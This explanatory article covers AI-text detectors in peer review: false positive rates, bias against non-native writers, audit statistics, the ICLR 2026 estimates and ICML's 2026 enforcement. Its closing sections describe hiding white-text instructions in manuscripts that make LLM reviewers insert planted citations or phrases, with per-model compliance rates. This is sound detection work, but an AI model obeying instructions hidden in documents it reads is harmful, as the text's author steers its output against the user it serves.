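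This doesn't rule out a modest gap. If those three years supplied about half of the applications, GPTZero wrongly flagged only around 30 people, too few to show whether one group's rate was, say, one and a half times the other's. Applicants to a competitive English-language programme also probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate. But a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious. Pangram's clean record on the old human reviews that Saha and colleagues tested is also evidence against a large gap, since those reviewers must have included many non-native writers.

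Older figures still circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. These rates are close to the 2023 results and should not be applied to current detectors that were not tested in those experiments.

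Text length may matter too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Many reviews are shorter than that. The same paper discusses autistic writers, who may also be at risk of false accusations, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

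Free detectors are much less predictable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On documents from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word rankings, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25.2%. The extreme rates partly reflect the researchers' use of the same cut-off, 0.5, for every detector, which doesn't suit all of them. The study included no manuscripts by native writers, so it doesn't measure bias between groups.

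It does show that after native speakers corrected the manuscripts, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the share flagged by another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. A researcher who pays a person to fix their English may therefore raise or lower their risk of being flagged, depending on which detector the organisers use.

### When the rules allow the help

Even a detector that never misreads unaided writing can harm non-native writers more than others. If a venue lets reviewers polish or translate their reviews with AI, a detector may correctly recognise that a machine chose the wording, and organisers may wrongly conclude that the reviewer broke the rules. People who need more help with English will face this more often. For any group of honest reviewers:

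share wrongly flagged = (share writing unaided × flag rate for unaided text) + (share using permitted help × flag rate for helped text)

Suppose a detector flags no reviews written without AI and 3% of reviews polished with AI, whether or not the reviewer is a native English speaker. If 60% of non-native speakers and 20% of native speakers polish their reviews with AI, organisers will wrongly suspect 1.8% of the first group and 0.6% of the second. The non-native speakers' risk is three times as high because they use AI for polishing three times as often.

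Non-native writers seem to use AI more. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research screened submissions to its journals with Pangram and found that authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to use LLMs. In Isley and colleagues' data for 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants to a master's programme and 38.6% of domestic ones. The gap between applicants who had and hadn't submitted English-test scores was smaller, so language may not be the only reason. The programme banned AI, so most of those flags were probably correct, but some would have been false accusations if it had allowed applicants to polish their essays with AI.

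In an appendix, Saha and colleagues tested several kinds of language help, including machine translation. They couldn't find a public collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, using Google Translate for one direction and DeepL for the other. Pangram labelled roughly 1% to 4.5% of the results "AI", depending on the language and the order of the tools. The rate for real reviewers could be lower, because their drafts would go through only one translation. It could also be higher if they used a chatbot, which may rephrase more freely than a translation tool.

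The 2.4% rate for reviews that an LLM polished under style instructions falls within the same range. None of the 100 reviews edited with Grammarly were labeled "AI", but if the true rate were also 2.4%, a sample of that size would contain no such labels about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that Grammarly is safer than an LLM with style instructions.

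Heavier rewriting with AI is much more likely to get an honest writer flagged. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers work at the University of Notre Dame and used Pangram's software with the company's support. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015, but after Gemini 3 Flash refined them, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%.

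These rates are far above the roughly 3% that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews, probably in large part because the prompts differed. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and sounded more human, while Saha and colleagues told the LLM to preserve the structure, meaning and technical content. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to "make this sound better" may get a rewrite more like Karr and colleagues' abstracts than Saha and colleagues' reviews. Karr and colleagues didn't test translation or compare native with non-native writers.

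The risk may also vary by field. Among abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 92.4% of the refined ones in theology and 69.9% in computer science. It also flagged 26.6% of the published originals in theology and 2.1% in chemistry, but some of those authors may have used AI, so these flags are not necessarily errors.

An honest reviewer who worries about being flagged may raise that risk by using a tool that rewrites text to sound human. Saha and colleagues put polished reviews through one such tool, Undetectable AI. The share of reviews that Pangram labeled "AI" rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%, but GPTZero's share rose from 3.0% to 65.6%.

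### The same person flagged repeatedly

Detectors may also wrongly flag the same reviewers repeatedly. If a person's usual vocabulary or sentence structure resembles AI text, it will do so in their next review too.

Suppose 10,000 reviewers each write five reviews without AI, and a detector wrongly flags 50 of the 50,000, or 0.1%. If the errors fall at random, about 50 people get one flag each, and probably nobody gets two. But if all the errors come from 20 people whose writing sets off the detector half the time, about 16 of them will get two or more flags. An organiser who assumes errors are random will take a second flag as near-proof of guilt, when it may only mean that the reviewer's usual style sets off the detector.

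The number of people falsely accused also depends on whether a detector's errors are independent. Requarth cites a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, for a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 texts. If errors were independent and a university checked all 500 to 1,000 pieces of work that a student submits over four years, 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused at some point. If errors clustered on the same students, fewer students would be accused, but each of them would be accused several times.

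Some evidence suggests that detectors tend to err on the same texts. In the 2023 experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would all have flagged about three at most. A second detector's flag is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, especially if both detectors respond to the same features of the writing.

There is less evidence on whether detectors repeatedly flag the same authors. Isley and colleagues studied applicants with five essays each. If errors were independent, the share of applicants with at least one false flag would be almost five times the share of essays falsely flagged. If all the false flags came from a few people whose essays always set off the detector, the two shares would be equal. Isley and colleagues report a higher rate for applicants than for essays, so the errors weren't completely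 clustered. The researchers did not test for partial clustering.

Nobody seems to have tested whether detectors repeatedly misjudge the same person's peer reviews. The reviews that Saha and colleagues used were too short to show whether a detector's errors recur even within one text. Outside researchers would struggle to run the test because public reviews are usually anonymous, but a venue knows who wrote each of its reviews and could run it easily.

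### Testing for bias on a venue's own reviews

A venue can start with reviews written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It should prefer unpublished reviews, since the detector's developers may have trained it on public ones, and it should check that the detector's terms protect the reviews it submits. It then runs the detector with the version and cut-off it plans to use, and compares the share of reviews flagged in each group of writers.

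Reviewers are hard to sort by first language. The country of a reviewer's institution is easy to look up but a poor guide, because many non-native English writers work in the United States or Britain. Sorting reviewers wrongly makes a real gap in false flags between the groups look smaller. A voluntary question about first language would work better, if the venue keeps the answers away from anyone who decides cases.

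A venue needs more reviews to measure rarer errors. If a detector flags none of *n* human reviews, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A venue would therefore need to test 300 human reviews from a group and get no flags to show that the group's rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Comparing two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews in each group is approximately:

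n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates.

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Reviews needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

A journal could detect a large bias, but only a very big conference with several years of records could detect an error rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. At Pangram's advertised error rate of one in 10,000, hardly any venue could detect a doubling. The formula is also rough when only a few flags are expected, so the venue should analyse the results with an exact test.

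These figures assume one review per person. Several reviews by the same person add less information if the detector's errors cluster by reviewer, so the venue should pick one review at random from each reviewer for the group comparison. It can then run the detector on the remaining reviews and check whether reviewers with one false flag get others more often than expected by chance.

Testing the effect of permitted help takes far fewer reviews, because the venue can compare each review with an edited copy of itself. It would polish or translate old reviews with the tools its reviewers commonly use, then count how many labels change. If six change from "human" to "AI" and none change the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the help truly changes 3% of reviews from "human" to "AI", around 300 reviews should be enough to show the effect. The venue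 can then survey how many native and non-native reviewers use each kind of help, and put the answers into the formula for the share wrongly flagged.

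## Estimating AI use and counting wrongful accusations

A detector that is too unreliable to justify accusing individual reviewers can still give a good estimate of how many reviews LLMs wrote. Suppose LLMs wrote 2,000 of a venue's 10,000 reviews, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 2,600 reviews, 1,800 correctly and 800 wrongly. An organiser who knows both error rates can use the 2,600 flags to calculate that LLMs wrote 2,000 reviews. But they can't tell which 800 flags are wrong, so acting on every flag would lead to 800 wrongful accusations.

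### Counting adjectives in 2023 reviews

The first well-known estimate for peer review did not classify individual reviews at all. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated all the reviews at a conference as a mixture of two kinds of text:

mixture = (1 − α)P + αQ

P describes how people write reviews, Q describes how an LLM writes them, and α is the share of text that an LLM wrote or substantially changed. The researchers estimated P from ICLR reviews written before ChatGPT and Q from reviews that they had an LLM write. To keep the problem manageable, they recorded only which adjectives occurred in each sentence. They then looked for the α that made the sentences in the new reviews most probable, by maximising

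Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the set of adjectives in sentence i.

A made-up example with a single adjective shows why this works for totals but not for individual cases. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new set of reviews, α must be 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. But a sentence containing "meticulous" has only a 55% chance of coming from an LLM, and 89% of LLM sentences don't contain the word. The real method does better because it combines many adjectives, but one review still contains far less evidence than 28,000 reviews.

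Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of old human reviews and LLM reviews, with known LLM shares between 0% and 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. The best ordinary detector they compared was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR reviews.

| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate for the first reviews after it |
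|---|---|---|
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| EMNLP (language technology) | no data | 16.9% |

The true share of AI text before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the middle column mostly measures the method's error. The researchers found no clear rise in AI text in reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals. The estimates measure the share of text, so 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten had an LLM write everything or that many reviewers each had it write a little. Having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar barely raised the estimate, but having it expand a reviewer's outline into a full review raised it about as much as having it write the review from scratch.

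The method can go wrong on other kinds of writing. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied it to the titles and abstracts of computer-science papers from 2020–2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written. The method estimated an AI share of 1.9% for ordinary research papers but 13.1% for literature surveys and position papers, presumably because these use more of the words that LLMs favour. Pangram flagged none of the papers it checked from the same period.

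### The 21% figure for ICLR 2026

In November 2025, Carnegie Mellon researcher Graham Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan ICLR's submissions and reviews, because he suspected that some reviews of his own paper were AI-generated. Pangram took up the offer and screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), the company's own account, reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved AI in some way.

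Pangram used EditLens, which sorted the reviews into five categories from "fully human-written" to "fully AI-generated", with three levels of AI editing in between. As a check, Pangram also ran EditLens on reviews from ICLR 2022. It wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited. It labelled none as fully AI-generated.

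Saha and colleagues object that the 21% probably includes many reviews to which a person contributed. The check on old reviews shows that Pangram rarely labels unaided human writing as AI, but not how it labels mixed writing. In their tests, Pangram labeled as "AI" most reviews that an LLM had expanded from a person's notes and about 20% of carelessly polished ones. ICLR allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with AI, so some who did so carelessly could have been trying to follow the rules.

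Emi has some evidence that reviewers were using AI for more than wording. Review scores rose with the amount of AI involvement EditLens detected. Emi argues that if reviewers had only used AI to reword their own opinions, average scores would have stayed the same. But reviewers who rely on AI may be more generous or less confident to begin with. The pattern is consistent with reviewers delegating their judgement to AI, but it doesn't establish how common this was.

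### Correcting a flagged share for both kinds of error

The flagged share is made up of correct and wrong flags. If s is the true share of violations:

flagged share = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate

Solving for s gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, originally developed for medical screening tests:

s = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

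Elazar and Antoniak used it to correct their adjective-based estimates, assuming that the method missed no AI text. The error rates that Saha and colleagues measured make it possible to correct Pangram's ICLR estimate for both false positives and missed AI text. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 97% for fully AI-written reviews and varies how the other reviewers worked.

| How the rule-abiding reviewers worked | False positive rate | Corrected share of AI-written reviews |
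|---|---|---|
| All wrote without AI | 0% | 21.6% |
| All polished carefully | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| Half wrote without AI, half polished carelessly | 10% | 12.6% |
| All polished carelessly | 20% | 1.3% |

The last row is an extreme case, but the table shows that a different assumption about how people polish can change the estimate by several percentage points. Random sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.3 points either way with 75,800 reviews.

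The correction also can't distinguish between reviews an LLM wrote from scratch and reviews it expanded from notes, because Pangram labels nearly all of both "AI". The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews with mostly AI-written wording, but not of the share whose reviewers contributed nothing.

When violations are rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the false positive rate. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 97% flags 4% of a venue's reviews. The corrected share is about 2.1% if the false positive rate is 2%, about 1% if the rate is 3.1%, and negative if the rate is 4.5%. The venue can conclude that violations are uncommon, but it can't estimate their share precisely.

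### Two detectors with different answers

Another way to test an estimate is to repeat it with a second detector. Gusev ran MELD and another free detector, GigaCheck, on 415,248 conference and journal reviews from 2023 onwards. He set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 0.1% of the same 110,080 older reviews.

| | GigaCheck flags it | GigaCheck doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| MELD flags it | 12.2% | 24.9% |
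| MELD doesn't | 2.1% | 60.8% |

MELD flagged 37.1% of the reviews and GigaCheck 14.3%. The two detectors agreed on 73% of reviews, but they would have agreed on 59% by flagging at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.34. Most of the reviews that MELD flagged would have passed if the organisers had chosen GigaCheck.

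The detectors even differ on whether AI use is growing. At ICLR, MELD flagged 17.8% of reviews in 2025, 44.6% in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027. GigaCheck flagged 15.9%, 16.5% and 16.8% in the same years.

MELD and GigaCheck have the same false positive rate on old reviews, but they disagree this much because they differ in what kinds of AI use they detect. Gusev had an LLM polish 2,100 human reviews, and MELD flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. GigaCheck also missed about a third of the reviews that five older LLMs had written from the paper, while MELD caught them all. MELD's count therefore includes many more polished reviews, and GigaCheck's omits some outright violations.

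In principle, a venue could use this difference to estimate both kinds of use. If a is the share of AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 and p the share of AI-polished ones, then, ignoring the tiny false positive rate on unaided writing:

MELD: 1.00a + 0.395p = 0.446

GigaCheck: 0.656a + 0.077p = 0.165

Solving gives about 17% AI-written and 70% polished. But GigaCheck caught 99% of reviews from two newer LLMs, and using 0.99 instead of 0.656 changes the estimates to about 10% AI-written and 88% polished. The rates also come from LLMs and prompts that ICLR's reviewers may not have used. The calculation shows how the same reviews can produce both a low and a high flag rate, but it isn't precise enough to determine the true shares.

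Nobody can tell whether a flag is right by reading the review. Demetrio and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged some of the reviews submitted to ICLR, but they had no way to check whether those flags were right, and they warned against using the tool to accuse anyone.

### Surveys and journal reviews

Surveys can cover uses that leave no trace in the text, but their results vary just as widely. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers used AI tools. In a smaller survey of physical scientists, IOP Publishing (2025) found that 32% had used generative AI when reviewing, and contrasted this with 12% in a 2024 survey by Wiley, another publisher. At ICML 2026, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using an LLM even though they were banned from doing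 so.

Part of the variation comes from differences in date, field and who chose to answer. The surveys also estimate the share of people who use AI, whereas detectors estimate the share of reviews that involve it. Someone who has used AI for one review out of ten counts as a user in a survey about whether people have ever used it. If everyone in the 32% used AI that rarely, only about 3% of reviews would involve it.

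The most common use of AI in the IOP Publishing survey was improving the flow and grammar of a finished review. The second was digesting or summarising the manuscript, which a detector will usually miss if the reviewer then writes the review unaided. Attitudes depended on whether respondents were considering AI use as authors or as reviewers. Of 345 respondents, 195 said they would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write reports on a paper they had co-authored.

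For journals, the best recent figures come from Gusev, who screened first-round reviews that five publishers and platforms had made public. The table shows the share that each detector flagged from 2024 onwards.

| Source | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000Research and sister platforms | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| Copernicus (geoscience) | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| *BMC Medicine* | 16.9% | 12.9% |
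| SciPost (physics) | 11.5% | 3.1% |

For comparison, MELD flagged between 0.7% and 2.6% of these sources' reviews from 2019–2023. Liang and colleagues found no sign of AI use in reviewing at the *Nature* journals, but AI use in journal reviewing has evidently spread well beyond machine learning since then. Its extent is uncertain because the columns differ.

A journal that keeps its reviews confidential can estimate AI use in them only by screening them itself, as the American Association for Cancer Research has done with submitted manuscripts. If the journal removes reviewers' names before screening and reports only the total number of flagged reviews, nobody learns who wrote them, so a wrong flag doesn't harm anyone.

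### Wrongful accusations among 75,000 reviews

Counting wrongful accusations requires a different calculation. Suppose a conference that allows AI only for polishing receives 75,000 reviews, about as many as ICLR 2026. LLMs wrote 15,000, people wrote 30,000 and polished them with AI, and people wrote 30,000 without AI. The organisers treat every review that Pangram labels "AI" as a violation, and Pangram makes errors at the rates in Saha and colleagues' tests.

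| Kind of review | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 15,000 | 97% | 14,550 |
| AI-polished | 30,000 | 3.1% | 930 |
| Human, without AI | 30,000 | 0% | 0 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged reviews that are violations, is 14,550 / (14,550 + 930), or 94%. About one accusation in 17 is wrong, and all 930 wrongful accusations are against people who used AI in a way the conference had told them was acceptable.

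Now suppose the policy works and AI-written reviews fall to 1,500, while the number of polished reviews stays at 30,000. The detector correctly flags 1,455 violations and still wrongly flags 930 polished reviews. The positive predictive value falls to 61%, so almost two in five accusations are wrong. Each flag becomes less trustworthy as violations fall, because honest reviewers still trigger the same number of false flags.

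In this second case, the detector can still be used to estimate the share of reviews that broke the rules. It flags 2,385 reviews, or 3.2%, and wrongly flags 1.27% of the rule-abiding ones. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share of 2%. But it corrects only the overall estimate, so the 930 rule-abiding reviewers who were wrongly flagged remain flagged.

The results also depend on which LLM people use for polishing. This table repeats both cases using Pangram's average false positive rate on polished reviews and its rates for two specific LLMs.

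| Polishing tool | Wrongful flags | Predictive value, 15,000 violations | Predictive value, 1,500 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (0.5%) | 150 | 99% | 91% |
| Average in the tests (3.1%) | 930 | 94% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 (5.5%) | 1,650 | 90% | 47% |

For 99% of their flags to be correct when there are 1,500 violations, the organisers could make no more than about 15 wrongful flags. That would require a false positive rate of about 0.05% on polished reviews, roughly one-sixtieth of the average in the tests.

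Saha and colleagues multiply a false positive rate of 3% by 75,000 reviews to get 2,250 wrongful accusations. That would be right if every reviewer had written their own review and polished it with AI. The example above gives a lower number because it assumes that only 30,000 reviews were written that way.

A small risk per review also adds up for each reviewer. At ICLR 2026, reviewers had five papers each on average, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. If a reviewer polishes all five reviews, and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag is:

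1 − (1 − 0.031)⁵ = 14.6%

If the 30,000 polished reviews came from 6,000 people with five each, and the errors were independent, about 870 of those people would face at least one false accusation. A person who polished five reviews at each of four such conferences would have a 47% chance of at least one. If the errors clustered completely, 186 people would instead have all five of their reviews flagged.

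### How many old reviews an audit needs

A venue can use reviews from before 2022 to measure a detector's overall false positive rate on unaided writing and any bias between groups. It should give the detector these reviews in the same format as new ones. If the venue chooses its own cut-off, it should use one set of old reviews to choose it and another to measure the errors, since a cut-off will look better on the reviews used to choose it.

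The limit of about 3/n for an audit with no errors comes from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that n human reviews all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. A venue therefore needs 30,000 clean reviews to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and more if the detector makes one or two mistakes.

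| False positive rate to prove | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A detector's true error rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is exactly one in 10,000, the detector has only a 5% chance of checking 30,000 reviews without an error. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

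Few venues have enough old reviews for the strictest test. Liang and colleagues count 40,132 for ICLR's conferences from 2018 to 2022, which would be enough. They count only 558 for CoRL in 2021, which could at best show a false positive rate below about 0.5%. Pangram labelled no ICLR 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated, but Liang and colleagues count only 13,161 reviews for that year, so the result supports a false positive rate below about one in 4,400, not the one in 10,000 that the company advertises.

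Cost is a smaller obstacle. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas calculated that Pangram charged about 2.3 cents each to check news articles averaging 460 words. At that price, checking 30,000 reviews of similar length would cost about $700.

Combining reviews from several venues gives a larger sample but can hide differences between them. Gusev's cut-off for MELD flagged 0.1% of old reviews overall, but up to 0.4% of those from a single source. A journal relying on the overall figure could therefore make up to four times as many false accusations as it planned for.

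A venue that allows polishing also needs a separate sample of polished reviews. In the example with 1,500 violations, the false positive rate on these reviews must be below 0.05%. To show that it is, the venue would need a sample of about 6,000 polished reviews in which the detector labels none as "AI".

### Setting the limit before choosing the detector

Under Jabarian and Imas's policy cap, organisers set the highest false positive rate they will accept before choosing a detector or cut-off. They can then pick the detector that misses the least AI text within that limit. The ranges in this comparison cover text from four LLMs.

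| Cap on false positives | AI text missed by Pangram | By OriginalityAI | By GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% |

GPTZero's performance drops suddenly because of how it scores texts. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every cut-off the researchers tried between 0.1 and 0.9, which suggests that it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Meeting a 0.5% cap on false positives therefore required a cut-off so high that the detector flagged nothing. A detector can perform well at one cap and be useless at a slightly stricter one, so venues should compare products at the cap they intend to use.

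The bottom row is less reliable, because the audit was too small to test such a strict cap.

A venue can set its cap by dividing the number of wrongful flags it would tolerate by its number of rule-abiding reviews. The conference in the first example has 60,000 such reviews, so if it will accept six wrongful flags, its cap is 6/60,000, or 0.01%. Under a polishing-only policy, the cap has to apply to polished reviews as well as unaided ones. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram labeled polished reviews "AI" at about 300 times that rate.

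Publishing the cap before screening starts also stops organisers from moving the cut-off once they have seen whom it flags. Jabarian and Imas expect error rates to keep changing as LLMs, detectors and evasion tools improve. They recommend repeating such audits routinely and publishing the results, as regulators do with bank stress tests.

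## Proof that does not rest on writing style

Organisers can only estimate a detector's false positive rate from past reviews, and the estimate may not hold for newer reviews or for every group of writers. The hidden-phrase test avoids this problem. Organisers hide instructions in a manuscript that make an LLM include randomly chosen phrases in any review it writes, then search the reviews for those phrases. Because the choice is random, they can calculate how often a human-written review would match by chance.

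In *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) worked out the statistics for the test and tried it on several LLMs. ICML used a version of the test in 2026 to enforce its ban on LLMs.

### Planting a phrase in the manuscript

The simplest way to hide an instruction is to put it in white text on a white page. A person reading the PDF doesn't see it, but an LLM receives it along with the rest of the paper.

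Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of hidden instruction. The first told the LLM to open its review with a made-up citation, combining one of 9,999 common surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024. The second told it to open with a phrase assembled from interchangeable words, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". The third told it to include a rare technical term in quotation marks. They hid each kind of instruction in 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, asked four LLMs to review the papers, and counted how many reviews contained the requested text. They also had LLMs paraphrase the reviews to see whether that text survived.

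| Planted text | Possible choices | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Survived paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up citation | 109,989 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94–100% |
| Opening phrase | 1,200 | 80% | 89% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 82% | 45% | 95% | 85% | 81–95% |

The made-up citation worked best and offered the most choices, which lowers the risk of a chance match. It also worked on grant applications, appearing in 89% of GPT-4o's reviews of 52 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. These models are now old, but when ICML's chairs tested newer ones shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, most of the models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

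### Why the reviewer's English doesn't matter

Suppose the organisers have a list of 1,000 phrases and draw one at random for each paper. If a reviewer who doesn't use an LLM happens to write five phrases from the list, the chance that one of them is the phrase drawn is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. A reviewer with a small English vocabulary may use different phrases from a native speaker, but the chance is the same for any five phrases on the list.

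The number of listed phrases in a review does matter, since a reviewer who somehow used 500 of them would match half the time. Rao and colleagues therefore set a limit, k, and never flag a review that contains more than k listed phrases. Their main result for a single review is:

false positive rate ≤ k / |W|

Here |W| is the number of phrases on the list. To prove the limit, take any review written without an LLM and count the listed phrases in it. If there are more than k, the test can't flag the review. If there are k or fewer, say v, the chance that the organisers drew one of them is v/|W|, which is at most k/|W|. The limit holds for every such review, so it also holds for any mixture of them, however people write.

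The proof assumes only that the draw didn't influence what the reviewer wrote. This is true of any reviewer who neither saw the hidden text nor used an LLM that received it.

Rao and colleagues' data fit the argument well. Reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT, contained an average of 4.56 of the 1,000 technical terms, so a term drawn at random should appear in about 0.46% of them. With a generous limit of 50 terms, the test flagged 0.48%. With the made-up citations and the opening phrases, it flagged none of the 10,022 reviews from 2021 and none of the 28,028 from 2024 that contained no planted text.

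The random draw also protects people whose natural style repeatedly sets off detectors. Rao and colleagues argue against searching for words that LLMs favour, even words that are rare in old human reviews, because a person who habitually uses such a word would match every time. With a new draw for each paper, a reviewer who matches once by chance is no more likely to match again.

### From one review to 53,000

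A large conference tests tens of thousands of reviews, so even a tiny risk of a false positive on each review can add up. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the reviews tested.

The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. It fails here. With 10,122 reviews, 109,989 possible citations and an acceptable risk of 5%, the limit on listed citations in each review would be:

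k = 0.05 × 109,989 / 10,122 = 0.54

A review must contain at least one listed citation to match, so a test with a limit below one can never flag anything.

Rao and colleagues instead count how many listed phrases the reviews actually contain. If the total is N, adding up the risk for each review gives:

family-wise error rate ≤ N / |W|

The ICLR 2021 reviews together contained only about 320 of the listed citations, so the chance of any false match among them was at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. If this count is too large, the organisers can leave out the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it. They have to do this before looking up which phrases they drew, or they could influence which reviews match.

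ICML made chance matches rarer still by drawing two phrases for each paper from a list of about 170,000 and flagging a review only if it contained both. The number of possible pairs is:

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate for reviewers under the ban at 0.0001. Spread over about 53,000 reviews, this gives a risk per review of:

0.0001 / 53,000 ≈ 2 in a billion

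That is about 27 times the chance of drawing one particular pair. The two figures are compatible because an ordinary review will contain several phrases from such a long list, and any two of them count as a pair, so eight phrases make 28 pairs. The chairs published the result without the calculation, but Rao and colleagues' formula would give the same answer if the average review contained about 27 pairs.

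Pangram also advertises an error rate of one in 10,000, but that is the rate for each text, whereas ICML's figure is the chance of any false positive at the whole conference. At Pangram's rate, a detector would wrongly flag about five of 53,000 human reviews. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.5%.

ICML's figure covers only coincidences. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text might quote it in the review to complain about it, so a person checked every flagged review for such innocent explanations.

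The random draw is essential because it keeps the error rate from depending on how reviewers write. NeurIPS also hid prompts in papers in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The planted phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", which many people might write unprompted. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper, its error rate depends on reviewers' writing, as a detector's does. The organisers may have varied or combined the phrases in ways she couldn't see, and they declined to discuss the details.

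### What ICML found

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted those reviews. For 51 people, the test had flagged more than half of their reviews, so ICML also deleted their other reviews and removed these people from the reviewer pool.

Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they served in that role, which also penalized their co-authors. ICML could have gone further, since its rules allow it to reject every paper by someone who breaks the LLM policy. The 497 papers made up about 2% of submissions, which Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* misreported as 2% of authors.

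Enforcement also made work for other people. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and area chairs had to look for new reviewers where ICML had deleted a review. Agarwal and colleagues thanked the reviewers who wrote in to admit the violation, but did not say how many did.

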